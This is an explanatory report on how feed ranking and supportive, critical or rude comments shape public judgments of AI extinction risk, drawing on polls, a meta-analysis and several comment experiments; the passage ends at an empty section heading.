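# How platform ranking and comment dynamics shape public beliefs about AI risk

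## What counts as a belief about AI risk, and how platforms could change it

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many people now see such warnings on platforms like YouTube, TikTok and X, where software selects and orders the posts each user sees (feed ranking). Each warning appears alongside replies, vote counts and the speaker's job title. Whether the ranking and this added information change what people believe depends partly on how belief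 is defined.

### Four parts of a risk judgment

A person's judgment of a risk has four parts: likelihood (how probable the danger is), severity (how bad it would be), worry (how much it troubles them) and priority (how high it ranks among their other concerns). Polls on AI show that these can be only weakly linked, even though a person who thinks extinction likely has an obvious reason to make it a high priority.

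The Argument, a US magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. As Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. Voters who expected extinction were therefore about as likely as other voters to put AI in their top two. Roughly 7% of them did, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the gap.

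The headline's "don't care" is an overstatement, though. Each voter could choose only two issues, and someone who chose prices and health care may still care a lot about AI. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, explained the gap differently, saying the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where exposure to AI is already highest. That fits their explanation, but two industries are limited evidence.

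AI looks like a much higher priority when people can rate it without giving anything up. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 8 in 10 US adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. But they didn't have to choose between goals, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that most also rated the environment and economic growth as highly important. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement is a third measure, and a lenient one, because a person can agree that AI belongs beside pandemics without ranking either very high. In a July 2023 poll of US voters, 70% agreed with it. The same public can therefore look nearly indifferent to AI or overwhelmingly alarmed, depending on how the pollster measures priority.

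*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a June 2023 online poll that measured several of these parts of belief in one sample of 2,407 US adults. It estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the CAIS statement, but that 68% worried "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. Half put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 15% or more. The most common answer was around 1%, but a minority with very high answers pulled the average up to 26%.

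Pollsters pay less attention to severity, perhaps because extinction seems so obviously severe. Differences in severity are more visible among lesser dangers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports separate ratings of likelihood and impact for 18 scenarios. US voters rated existential risks as more likely than AI experts did. They also rated deliberate misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did. Experts' severity ratings can also differ from their own top concerns. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts and 24 risks, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th by severity but 8th among the risks that experts picked as top concerns. The study's design may explain some of this difference, since experts rated severity only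 in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list.

Even likelihood, the simplest of the four, depends on the answer format. In an earlier survey by the same research group, Rethink Priorities, an estimated 66% of US adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely" on a verbal scale. If opinion did not change between that survey and the June poll, at least 16% of the public would have both called extinction "not at all likely" and given it a chance of 15% or more. People seem to come up with a number when a pollster asks, rather than already having one in mind.

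### What "concerned" measures

The most common poll question about AI and extinction asks how concerned people are, without asking for a number. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

That wording combines at least two things. One respondent may think the chance is 1 in 1,000 but answer "very concerned" because nothing could be worse. Another may put the chance at 1 in 5 but answer "not very" because they feel the matter is out of anyone's hands. The first has reported severity and the second something closer to worry, so a pollster who ranks them by their answers gets the order of their likelihood estimates backwards. Respondents also guess at what the interviewer wants to know, and someone who wants to convey that extinction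 would be terrible can only do so through the concern scale. This probably raises reported concern.

In a second poll that month, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of extinction, with separate questions on how likely each was and how concerned they were about it. The results are too old to represent current public opinion, but they still clearly show the two measures side by side.

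| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The two figures nearly match for AI but differ by 20 points for an act of God, so the distinction matters. In the same poll, 43% of respondents said they were concerned about the end of the human race before they were given any particular cause, and 66% then said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Extinction by nuclear weapons cannot be more probable than extinction by any means, and it is no worse, so neither probability nor severity can explain the extra 23 points. Naming a cause apparently makes people more willing to say they are concerned.

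Pollsters still use the word "concerned." The headline figure in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the 73% who were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the concerned share of US liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%. That figure alone doesn't show whether liberals now think AI is more likely to end humanity or only find the prospect more upsetting.

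Prompting also affects people's answers about likelihood. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov offered a list of causes the year before, about 17% picked AI. Climate change fell from 58% unprompted to 38% with the list, probably because people nearly always wrote three answers but tended to tick only two. AI's share was higher with the list even though people gave fewer answers, which is stronger evidence that prompting matters. Rethink Priorities suggested that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but hold back for fear of looking silly. A social platform could change the first by repeatedly bringing the idea to mind, and the second by showing that other people take it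 seriously.

### The path from a post to a belief

Suppose an engineer posts a two-minute video warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Several things have to happen before the video can change a stranger's judgment and, through that stranger, reach anyone else.

1. The platform's software scores the video against other posts and gives it a place in the stranger's feed.
2. The stranger scrolls far enough to see it, and stops.
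3. They take in the video together with what surrounds it. There are comments, which may support or oppose the warning and may be polite or rude. There are also popularity cues, meaning visible counts of views, likes or votes. From these the stranger may form an estimate of what most other people think, known as the perceived opinion climate.
4. They attribute the claim to someone. A job title, a former employer or a verification badge is a credential signal, a visible mark of expertise or access.
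5. They judge the claim, and one or more of the four parts of their risk judgment shifts, or none does.
6. They react by watching to the end, liking, replying, sharing or scrolling on. The platform records these actions, called engagement, and uses them when it ranks the video for the next person.

The last step makes the path a loop. It also means the platform collects data on what viewers do, not on what they believe. A ranking system that counts replies may treat a reply mocking the engineer much like one from someone the engineer persuaded, so a warning can spread widely among people who do not believe it.

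An influence at one step may change only some of the four parts of the judgment. Repeated exposure might raise AI's priority without changing the estimated probability of extinction, just as a week of burglary stories can make crime feel urgent to someone whose estimate of the burglary rate hasn't changed. A credential signal seems more likely to change the estimated probability, since it suggests whether the speaker knows the subject. These are guesses until someone tests them, and a study that measures only "concern" cannot distinguish the two effects.

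### What each kind of study can establish

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen respondents different material and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, any difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the material. Hoes and Gilardi used this design to study AI risk. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that people shown existential-risk narratives became more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about current harms. The design's weakness is that the researcher, rather than a platform, delivers the message, so it reaches people whose feeds would never have carried it. Most such studies also measure the effect only minutes later.

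Small experiments can also miss useful effects. YouGov's second 2023 poll tested different wordings of a question about a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with a bare question, 61% when the question mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 333 people per version, chance alone could easily produce gaps of up to about 7 points, so the experiment could miss a real effect of 4 points, which would be useful to a campaigner.

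A field experiment randomly changes what people see when they use a platform as usual, for instance by reordering the feeds of half the volunteers for a month. It includes the early steps of the path, where people skip things, get bored and close the app. But the cause of any effect is harder to identify, because a reordered feed differs from the original in many ways at once, including topics, tone and authors. An experiment on a few thousand users also leaves everyone else's feed unchanged, so it will miss any change in what people post that would come from changing the whole platform.

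Observational studies record what people see, post and believe without changing any of it. They are the way to find out how common something is, such as how many AI videos discuss extinction, or who watches them, but causes are harder to establish. In YouGov's data, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never did. Using the tools may make people more concerned, but age could account for much of the gap if young people use them more, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned and only 30% of those 65 and older. Comparing people by news source raises a similar problem. Jain (2026), in *Four things I changed my mind on after a year of polling*, found that people who got their news from Twitter were the only ones among whom positive views of the US immigration enforcement agency exceeded 40% after shootings in Minneapolis that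 January. He allowed that these could be "pure selection effects", meaning that people who already held certain views chose Twitter and it didn't change anyone's mind.

### Reading the sizes of effects

A correlation (r) describes how closely two measurements move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both always rise together). In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reported r = −0.22 between conservatism and concern about AI-driven inequality among 403 Americans in October 2025. Squaring r gives the share of variation the two have in common, here about 5%. Many conservatives in that sample were therefore more concerned than many progressives. The published percentages from The Argument's poll imply an r of about 0.04 between thinking extinction likely and ranking AI in the top two.

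The standardized difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If people who watched a warning average 54 on a 100-point worry scale, people who did not average 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then d = 4/20 = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. A randomly chosen person who watched the warning would then have about a 56% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person who did not, where 50% would mean no difference. Elsey and Moss put the same probability at 52% when they compared worry about AI in June 2023 with worry in April, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.07. With two groups of equal size, a d of 0.2 is the same as an r of about 0.1, which helps when comparing a study that reports d with one that reports r.

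Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. The rise in support for a pause from 57% to 61% is 4 percentage points, or a 7 percent increase, and press releases sometimes report the larger number. A shift among a video's viewers has a smaller effect on the national figure. If a video raises the share of its viewers who think extinction likely by 5 points, and a tenth of the country watches it, the national figure rises by half a point. YouGov's poll of 1,000 people had a margin of error of about 3 points, which is larger than that change.

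## How supportive and critical comments change readers' judgments

Comment valence is whether a comment supports or opposes the message it responds to. Researchers usually call supportive comments positive and opposing ones negative, which can be confusing because the labels describe agreement with the message, not the commenter's mood. Under a video warning that AI could wipe out humanity, "We're all going to die" is a positive comment and "Relax, this will cure cancer" is a negative one. Valence is also separate from rudeness, since people can disagree politely.

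### What 44 experiments found on average

Chen and Xia (2024), in *Are online users influenced by what other users say?*, combined the available experiments in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. They searched 12 databases in December 2021 and August 2022 and found 4,729 items. They included only experiments that compared positive with negative comments and measured at least one of five outcomes. Screening left 42 articles, and their reference lists supplied 15 more, which together contained 64 studies. If a study did not report enough data to calculate an effect, Chen and Xia asked its researchers for the data and dropped the study if two requests failed. The abstract reports a final count of 44 studies, but the results section reports 48.

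| Outcome | r | Equivalent d | Studies | Signs of publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of the message | .22 | 0.45 | 10 | No |
| Beliefs and attitudes about the issue | .29 | 0.61 | 31 | No |
| Behavior and intended behavior | .09 | 0.18 | 13 | No |
| Voicing opinions that match the comments | .26 | 0.54 | 5 | Yes |
| Emotions | .16 | 0.32 | 4 | Yes |

The last two averages are probably the least trustworthy because of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to get published while null results do not. The third column uses the conversion d = 2r/√(1 − r²), which assumes two groups of equal size. For beliefs and attitudes, this gives 0.58/0.957, or about 0.6. A randomly chosen reader of positive comments would then have about a 67% chance of agreeing with the message more than a randomly chosen reader of negative comments.

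The average for beliefs covers very different results, though. Chen and Xia estimated that 93% of the variation between those 31 studies' correlations reflected real differences rather than chance. They ranged from −.09, for attitudes to e-cigarettes, to .72, for attitudes to a brand. Most of the largest correlations came from studies of brands, a political candidate's trustworthiness and a couple's relationship status on Facebook, where readers had little other information.

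Ten of the 31 studies are closer to AI risk because they dealt with health hazards or disputed foods: smoking, marijuana, e-cigarettes, flu vaccines, COVID-19 vaccines, home birth, organic food, nanotechnology in food and, in two studies, genetically modified food. Their median correlation is only about .10, a d of 0.2. In the largest, with 1,128 participants, the correlation was .41 for opinions of home birth, so large effects on health questions are possible. But .10 is a better starting guess than .29 for a warning about a technology.

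Chen and Xia also looked for moderators, which are study features associated with larger or smaller effects. The clearest was whether the comments all agreed. The correlation with beliefs was .38 when they did and .14 when a few dissented, and the smaller correlation could be due to chance. For behavior, the correlations were .15 and .02. Real comment sections usually contain some disagreement, so the smaller figures are probably more realistic.

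The correlation for readers' evaluations of the original message was .17 when the message was news and .29 when it was other material, perhaps because people already have settled opinions of news outlets. Whether the message was news made no reliable difference to readers' beliefs about the issue.

In Chen and Xia's meta-analysis, studies that showed readers more comments found larger effects on evaluations of the message but smaller effects on beliefs and behavior. Chen and Xia suggested that a long thread is harder to digest. But the studies also differed in subject. Two that showed only two comments, with correlations of .62 and .68, were about a political candidate and a brand. By contrast, an experiment by Zerback and Fawzi, which Chen and Xia describe, varied the number of comments directly and found that ten comments about evicting violent immigrants shifted readers' opinions, while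 two did not. The pattern in the meta-analysis may therefore have more to do with the subjects researchers chose than with the length of the thread.

### Comments compared with no comments

All of these averages compare positive comments with negative ones. A gap of 0.6 standard deviations could mean that positive comments raise agreement by 0.3 and negative comments lower it by 0.3, or that positive comments have no effect and negative comments lower it by 0.6. Someone deciding whether to switch off the comments under an AI warning needs to know which is true, and an experiment can show this only if it includes a group that sees no comments.

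Experiments that include a group that sees no comments suggest that the effect comes mostly from critical comments. In *Comments and Credibility*, Naab, Heinbach and colleagues (2020) gave 226 German students an article that dismissed "superfoods" as a sales pitch. Some saw two comments praising the article, some saw two criticizing it, and some saw none. Readers of the critical comments rated the article's credibility at 3.06 out of 5, while the other two groups both rated it at 3.64. Supportive comments had no visible benefit, although the comparison is slightly flawed because the students who saw no comments also saw no newspaper's name.

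A much larger experiment found the same asymmetry between opposing and supportive comments, but with a smaller effect. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, showed 3,868 US adults three posts promoting racial justice. Each post had no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing ones, all written by real Facebook users. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the posts by about 0.12 standard deviations. They also cut the share of people who pledged part of a possible lottery prize to the organization behind the posts, from 73% to about 68%. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or pledges. Donati and Song argue that a supportive comment mostly repeats the post, so a reader who averages the two ends up where the post alone would have left them.

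*The processing and evaluation of news content on social media is influenced* (2021) reports an experiment in which people read a news item with positive comments, negative comments or both on a website built to look like Facebook. Negative comments made readers agree less with the item, find it less credible and be less willing to share it, even when positive comments appeared beside them.

That may be consistent with the meta-analysis, in which mixed comments had little effect. Chen and Xia compared mostly positive threads with mostly negative ones, and both kinds contain some opposition. If one or two opposing comments account for most of the shift in opinion, readers of both threads will move away from the message by similar amounts, and the difference between them will be small even though the comments influenced both groups. Kuttschreuter and Hilverda's study of nanotechnology in food,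 one of the ten mentioned earlier, supports this reading. People who saw only favorable comments thought the food less risky than people who saw mixed or only unfavorable comments. If this reading is right, adding supportive comments would do little to make a warning persuasive again after it has drawn a few dismissive replies.

Opposing comments can also make a post look more successful. In a field experiment, Donati and Song showed about a million Facebook users a sponsored post about environmental justice and randomly varied its comments. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by 43% and clicks on the link by 15%. Most of the additional reactions and replies were supportive, possibly because people who agreed with the post wanted to defend it. A campaign group that tracked only engagement would conclude that opposing comments were helping, even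 though the survey experiment found that similar comments reduced both sympathy and donations.

### Arguments, apparent majorities and doubts about the source

An opposing comment could change a reader's mind in at least three ways. Under the engineer's video from the previous section, a comment like "These systems stop working when someone cuts the power" gives the viewer an argument. Thirty replies like "nobody believes this" suggest that most people disagree, which changes the perceived opinion climate. "He's only saying this to sell his book" gives the viewer a reason to doubt the engineer. Many comments do more than one of these, and most experiments cannot fully separate their effects.

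The best evidence on how arguments in comments affect readers comes from *User-generated opinion* (Winter, Krämer and Liang, 2017), which reports two experiments with 252 participants, mostly German students. They read an article presenting genetically modified food as a chance to cure world hunger. Some also saw four comments below it, three of which opposed the technology. In one version, the comments gave reasons, such as that hunger comes from poor distribution of food rather than too little production. In another, they only stated opinions, such as that the technology was against nature.

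In the first experiment, when the article appeared on the site of a respected national newspaper, readers who saw no comments rated the technology 4.15 on a seven-point scale. Those who saw bare opinions rated it 4.17, and those who saw reasoned comments rated it 3.39, a drop of about 0.6 standard deviations. This evidence is thin, because each group had only about 20 people and the pattern disappeared on the site of a less respected regional newspaper, where readers who saw no comments gave the lowest rating. In the second experiment, on another regional newspaper's site, comments had no detectable effect. Winter and colleagues concluded that readers pay less attention to comments on less reputable sites, but with 92 participants the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

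Other results suggest that a comment may not need an argument to persuade readers. The negative comments in the 2021 Facebook-like experiment were subjective, emotional and fallacious, but still persuaded people. The comments that Donati and Song collected were similar, and fewer than one in five included any reason for the position taken. A comment can also persuade by stating something false. *What to Believe?* (Anspach and Carlson, 2018) reports an experiment in which readers tended to repeat incorrect facts from a comment rather than the correct ones in the article preview.

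Opinions given without arguments may influence readers by suggesting what other people think. Lee and Jang (2010), in *What Do Others' Reactions to News on Internet Portal Sites Tell Us?*, found that dissenting comments led readers to believe that public opinion was further from the article's position, whether or not they enjoyed complex thinking. Only readers less inclined to analytical thinking changed their own opinions, and Winter and colleagues describe that effect as marginal.

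*Who's right* reports two experiments (178 participants in total) on a blog article about the dangers of violent video games. This is a fairly close parallel to an AI warning, since the article describes a danger and the visible reactions dismiss it. Readers saw comments with arguments, comments with only opinions, ratings, or nothing. Parents, who took part in the first experiment, used the comments and ratings to infer what other people thought but barely changed their own attitudes. The second experiment tested students, who had less at stake, and the comments persuaded them. Involvement is a plausible reason for the difference, but parents and students also differ in other ways, such as age and experience with games.

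If readers do use comments as an informal poll, they are relying on an unrepresentative sample. Before their main experiment, Donati and Song showed their posts to about 135,000 Facebook users. Between 0.8% and 1.3% of them commented, depending on the area's politics, and only about 0.3% left supportive comments. But 7% to 9.5% gave a supportive reaction such as a like. Someone reading the comments would have seen mostly opposition, even though supportive reactions outnumbered all comments combined by at least five to one.

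Still, changes in perceived public opinion don't explain all the effects of comments. Donati and Song paid participants for accurate guesses about how many others in the study held a conservative view on racial inequality. After reading opposing comments, Democrats thought progressive views were less common. Republicans and independents showed no clear change. But the comments reduced donations among both Democrats and Republicans, so something else must have contributed, at least among Republicans. Winter and colleagues likewise found no change in perceived public opinion in the experiment where reasoned comments changed attitudes.

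The remaining possibility is that critical comments make readers doubt the source. In their second experiment, Naab and colleagues recruited 464 people through Facebook groups and showed them a pro-vaccination article from a fictitious news magazine. A commenter accused the magazine of bias and said that the drug industry influenced the science. On its own, the comment made no reliable difference to the article's credibility, which was 4.62 out of 7 with the comment and 4.69 without it. When the same comment had 33 likes, credibility fell to 4.06, so readers may need some sign that many others agree with the accusation.

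A reply could restore some of the credibility an article lost to a critical comment. The article's credibility averaged 4.67 when another user defended it and 4.34 when nobody answered the critic. When the magazine's own moderator posted a similar defense, the average was 4.42, which was not reliably higher than with no reply. The difference between the user's and the moderator's results could be due to chance, but it would make sense for readers to give less weight to a magazine's defense of its own article.

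Critical comments can also make readers doubt posts that are false. Kluck, Schaewitz and Krämer showed 240 people a false news post on Facebook and found that negative comments weakened its impact, while numerical credibility ratings had no effect. Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) tested corrections by ordinary users in Germany, Italy and the UK, on topics that included climate change and 5G. Across more than 170,000 observations, the corrections made false news seem less accurate. A skeptical comment under an AI video can therefore leave viewers better or worse informed, depending on whether the video was right.

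### Experiments on video

Many AI warnings are videos, but most research on comments is about written news. *Understanding news-related user comments and their effects* (Kubin, Merz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 248 studies of comments on news. About nine in ten looked only at written articles. Ten studies covered YouTube, and none covered TikTok.

Most of the YouTube experiments in Chen and Xia's meta-analysis used public service announcements. In a 2010 study by Walther and colleagues, 152 people watched an anti-marijuana announcement with five comments that either supported or ridiculed it. People who saw supportive comments thought better of the announcement than those who saw ridicule (r = .32), but the two groups' views on marijuana hardly differed (r = .08, not significant). In a 2018 study also led by Walther, 191 people watched a video about saving water, and the comments again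 affected how they rated the video (r = .21). In a third YouTube study, on corporate responsibility, the comments had almost no correlation with attitudes to the company (r = .04).

Shi, Messaris and Cappella's experiment on antismoking announcements did not use YouTube, but it is useful because it measured perceived risk. Among 404 participants, comment valence had a correlation of .11 with attitudes and perceived risk of smoking, and .02 with intention to quit.

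These studies suggest that comments change what viewers think of a video more than what they think of the danger it describes. A viewer who sees commenters ridicule an AI warning could decide the video was silly without changing their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This pattern may not hold for AI, though, because most adults have known about marijuana and smoking for years, and a few comments are unlikely to change opinions that old. Opinions about extinction from AI are newer and may change more easily.

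### Would comments under AI warnings have the same effect?

No published experiment appears to have varied the comments under a warning about AI risk. The nearest is *From Doubt to Action* (2025), which varied whether AI-generated comments approved or disapproved of a health post. Any estimate of how comments change readers' judgments about AI risk therefore has to come from studies of other topics.

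The main reason to expect larger effects is that AI risk is unfamiliar to many people. In *Influence of social media comments on opinions about news*, 220 Americans and 220 Germans rated real Facebook headlines alongside real comments. In both countries, people moved their opinions toward the comments, and they moved further when their existing attitudes were weak or they had little confidence in their first answer. Many people's views on AI and extinction are similarly weak or uncertain. As the previous section showed, people often seem to give a probability only because a pollster asked for one. The students in the video game experiments, who had little personal stake in the subject, also fit this pattern.

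But firm opinions don't fully protect people from the influence of comments. Opposing comments moved attitudes on race, one of the most divisive subjects in US politics, by 0.12 standard deviations, with little sign of a difference between parties. A drop in agreement of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, compared with seeing no comments, seems a reasonable guess for someone who has just watched an AI warning and read only dismissive replies. The lower end matches Donati and Song's result, and the upper end allows for less firmly held attitudes. If worry has a standard deviation of 20 on a 100-point scale, that range is 2 to 6 points.

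A guess like that applies only to people who read the comments, and experiments are designed so that nearly everyone does. Winter and colleagues even excluded participants who said they had not read the comments or ratings. On a real platform, many people never read them. In Donati and Song's survey, 86% said they read comments at least sometimes. But Facebook hides the comments on an advertisement until the user opens it, and in their field experiment only about 3 in 1,000 people did. Advertisements are an extreme case because people scroll past them. Viewers who choose to watch a video are presumably more curious about the replies. Even so, if one viewer in ten reads the comments and those readers' worry falls by 4 points, the average across all viewers falls by only 0.4 points.

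Timing also inflates the results, because these experiments generally measure opinions within minutes, and a reader may have forgotten the comments by the next day. But people who follow AI news may see similar comments every week, and a single exposure cannot show whether the effects build up. Dobber and Hameleers (2025) provide some of the limited evidence on this in *The Social Media Comment Section as an Unruly Public Arena*. They surveyed 906 people in the Netherlands three times and found that those who read more comments by the second survey had become more mistrustful of the news media by the third. They did not assign people to read comments, so some other change in participants' lives or in the news could have caused both the reading and the mistrust. If the link is causal, hostile comments may have a lasting effect on whom people trust, which would also affect how they receive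 the next warning.

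## Whether rude comments make a technology seem riskier

Incivility is rudeness in a comment, such as insults or profanity. Suppose two people reply to the engineer's video warning. One writes, "I'm not convinced, because we could just turn the machines off." The other writes, "Only a moron would fall for this. We could just turn the machines off." Both reject the warning for the same reason, but only the second comment is uncivil. Comments that support the warning can be uncivil too, such as "Anyone who isn't terrified is an idiot."

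People disagree about what counts as rude. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2025), an article about political campaigns, treats incivility as a matter of perception. This difficulty also appears in experiments. Lu and Tu (2024) wrote polite and rude comments about wearing masks for *The Impact of Comment Slant and Comment Tone on Digital Health Communication*. Readers rated the rude comments 1.92 on a seven-point scale of civility and the polite ones only 4.28, barely above the midpoint.

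### The nanosilver experiment

The idea that rude comments affect how people see a technology comes mainly from *The "Nasty Effect"* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014). The researchers wanted to see how people form new opinions, so they studied nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the smallest scales, which most of the public knew little about. US participants read an invented blog post about both the benefits and the risks of nanosilver, tiny particles of silver that kill bacteria but may contaminate water.

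Participants then read comments under the post, some welcoming the technology and some warning about it. Brossard and Scheufele (2013), two of the researchers, explained in *Reader comments reduce credibility of online stories* that half the participants saw polite comments and half saw the same content with insults or swearwords added, so only the tone differed. One rude comment called people idiots if they didn't see the benefits, and another called them stupid if they weren't thinking about the fish. Afterward, participants answered questions about how risky they thought the technology was.

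Published accounts differ on the number of participants. Brossard and Scheufele gave 1,183, as did Mother Jones (2013), citing the paper. A University of Wisconsin–Madison press release, *Trolls win* (2013), gave 2,338. None of these sources explains the difference, but 1,183 is about half of 2,338, so the experiment may have used half of a larger survey sample. The smaller number is safer to use for the comparison between polite and rude comments.

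Anderson and colleagues predicted that rude comments would make readers see more risk on average, according to a summary of the paper in Philippines Basic Education's *On Online Trolls and Blogs* (2013). Neither that summary nor the paper's abstract reports finding such an increase. Instead, they report that the effect of rudeness depended on the reader. After rude comments, people who already supported nanotechnology tended to see less risk, and people who didn't support it tended to see more. Rude comments were also associated with higher perceived risk among highly religious readers and lower perceived risk among less religious ones. The researchers had also expected the effect to depend on how familiar readers felt with nanotechnology, but they found no reliable difference.

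An interaction like this can leave the average risk rating unchanged. Suppose that after polite comments, supporters rate the risk at 4 out of 10 and opponents at 6. After rude comments, supporters rate it at 3 and opponents at 7. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 5 both times, but the gap between them doubles from 2 points to 4.

The researchers gave some percentages in a conference talk before the paper appeared. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported them, and Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* quoted that report. The percentages cover only participants who were already wary of nanotechnology.

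| Comments under the post | Saw high risk | Saw low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 46% | 43% |
| Rude | 52% | 32% |

Rude comments therefore led this group to see more risk, mostly by reducing the share who saw little. If half of the 1,183 participants were wary, each row describes about 300 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of up to 8 points. The 6-point rise in the share who saw high risk is therefore weak evidence, while the 11-point fall in the share who saw low risk is stronger evidence.

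### How the finding changed in the press

*Trolls win*, released before the paper came out, correctly reported that name-calling could either raise or lower a technology's perceived risk, depending on the reader's predisposition. Many people instead concluded that ruder comments make a technology look more dangerous, as an early university press release had stated directly. The journalist Paul Raeburn quoted that release because the researchers said only that rude comments "polarized" readers in their own summary, and he couldn't tell from it whether people had become more afraid or less.

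The researchers sometimes blurred the difference between polarizing readers and turning them against the technology on average. Brossard and Scheufele wrote that a single insult was enough to make participants think the technology's downside was greater. In an NPR interview published by WFDD, a public radio station, Brossard said that readers of rude comments became polarized and then described them as "more against the technology." A group can polarize without its average opinion becoming more negative, and the paper's abstract reports only polarization.

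Popular Science magazine cited the experiment in 2013 when it shut off comments on most of its articles, and its online content editor wrote that comments "can be bad for science," according to MPR News' *Are online comments 'bad for science'?* (2013). But everyone in the experiment saw comments, and Brossard corrected the NPR host, who assumed that one group had seen none. The results are a reason to remove insults, but they don't show whether readers would be better off with no comments.

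### Why rudeness might divide readers

The researchers offered two explanations that lead to different predictions. Brossard told NPR that people use rudeness as a mental shortcut for making sense of complicated subjects. If readers take a nasty argument as a sign that something is wrong with the technology, everyone should see more risk. In the paper, the researchers suggest instead that readers find rude comments hostile and fall back on their existing values rather than the information in front of them. That would move readers' perceptions of risk in opposite directions, as the researchers found.

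Mother Jones connected the result to motivated reasoning, the tendency to defend what one already believes. In this account, an insult provokes an emotional reaction, and the reader then thinks up reasons to support their own side. This seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Participants read insults aimed at both camps, so we can't tell whether supporters held their views more firmly because opponents had insulted them or because their own side's insults had energized them.

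A third possibility is that rudeness makes the commenter look bad, so a rude comment persuades fewer people than a polite one with the same message. This could reduce polarization if people stop listening to the rudest members of their own side.

### Attempts to find the effect again

*Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020) ("Is there a 'nasty effect'?"), a German-language report from Zurich, repeated the nanosilver experiment, added nuclear power as a second technology, and took account of how strongly people held their existing attitudes. The researchers surveyed 162 people at the University of Zurich and randomly assigned each to either nanotechnology or nuclear power.

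They found no nasty effect for nanotechnology. For nuclear power, rudeness mattered only in combination with the reader's existing attitude. The failure to repeat the original result counts less against it because the study was so small. If half of each group saw rude comments, only about 40 people read each version, and chance alone could produce a gap of more than 0.4 standard deviations. The nuclear power result is uncertain for the same reason. Still, it fits Scheufele's earlier prediction to Mother Jones that rude comments would have more effect on subjects like climate change, where readers already have established values.

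Lu and Tu's experiment on masks is a better test of rudeness among people with firm opinions, although it measured what people planned to do rather than how much risk they saw. In September 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited Americans online and kept only those who were for or against wearing masks in public. The 522 participants read a Facebook post promoting masks with four comments below it. The comments were either for or against masks, and either polite or rude. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to wear a mask in public the next week.

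| Comments under the post | Mask opponents | Mask supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Against masks, polite | 4.87 | 6.06 |
| Against masks, rude | 5.31 | 6.16 |
| For masks, polite | 5.59 | 5.80 |
| For masks, rude | 5.24 | 5.95 |

In Lu and Tu's study, mask opponents were more willing to wear a mask after reading rude comments against masks than after reading polite ones, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Lu and Tu had expected people to overlook rudeness from their own side. Rude comments in favor of masks also seemed to persuade opponents less than polite ones, but that gap could be due to chance. Mask supporters barely reacted to tone. These results are what we would expect if rudeness discredits the commenter. If it had polarized readers, as it did in the nanosilver experiment, mask opponents should have become less willing to wear a mask.

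Vargiu and colleagues (2024) expected rudeness to make an argument less persuasive, but found that it didn't necessarily do so. They asked 1,340 people in Switzerland and 1,820 in the United States for their opinion on a controversial political issue, showed them a polite or rude argument about it, and asked again. The rudeness was in the argument itself, and readers may react differently to rude comments from strangers.

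These experiments suggest that rude comments can polarize readers, but not reliably. The original experiment was fairly large and used a sample representative of the US population. But the only direct replication here was too small to be conclusive, and the results of the mask experiment count against polarization.

### Insults aimed at the speaker

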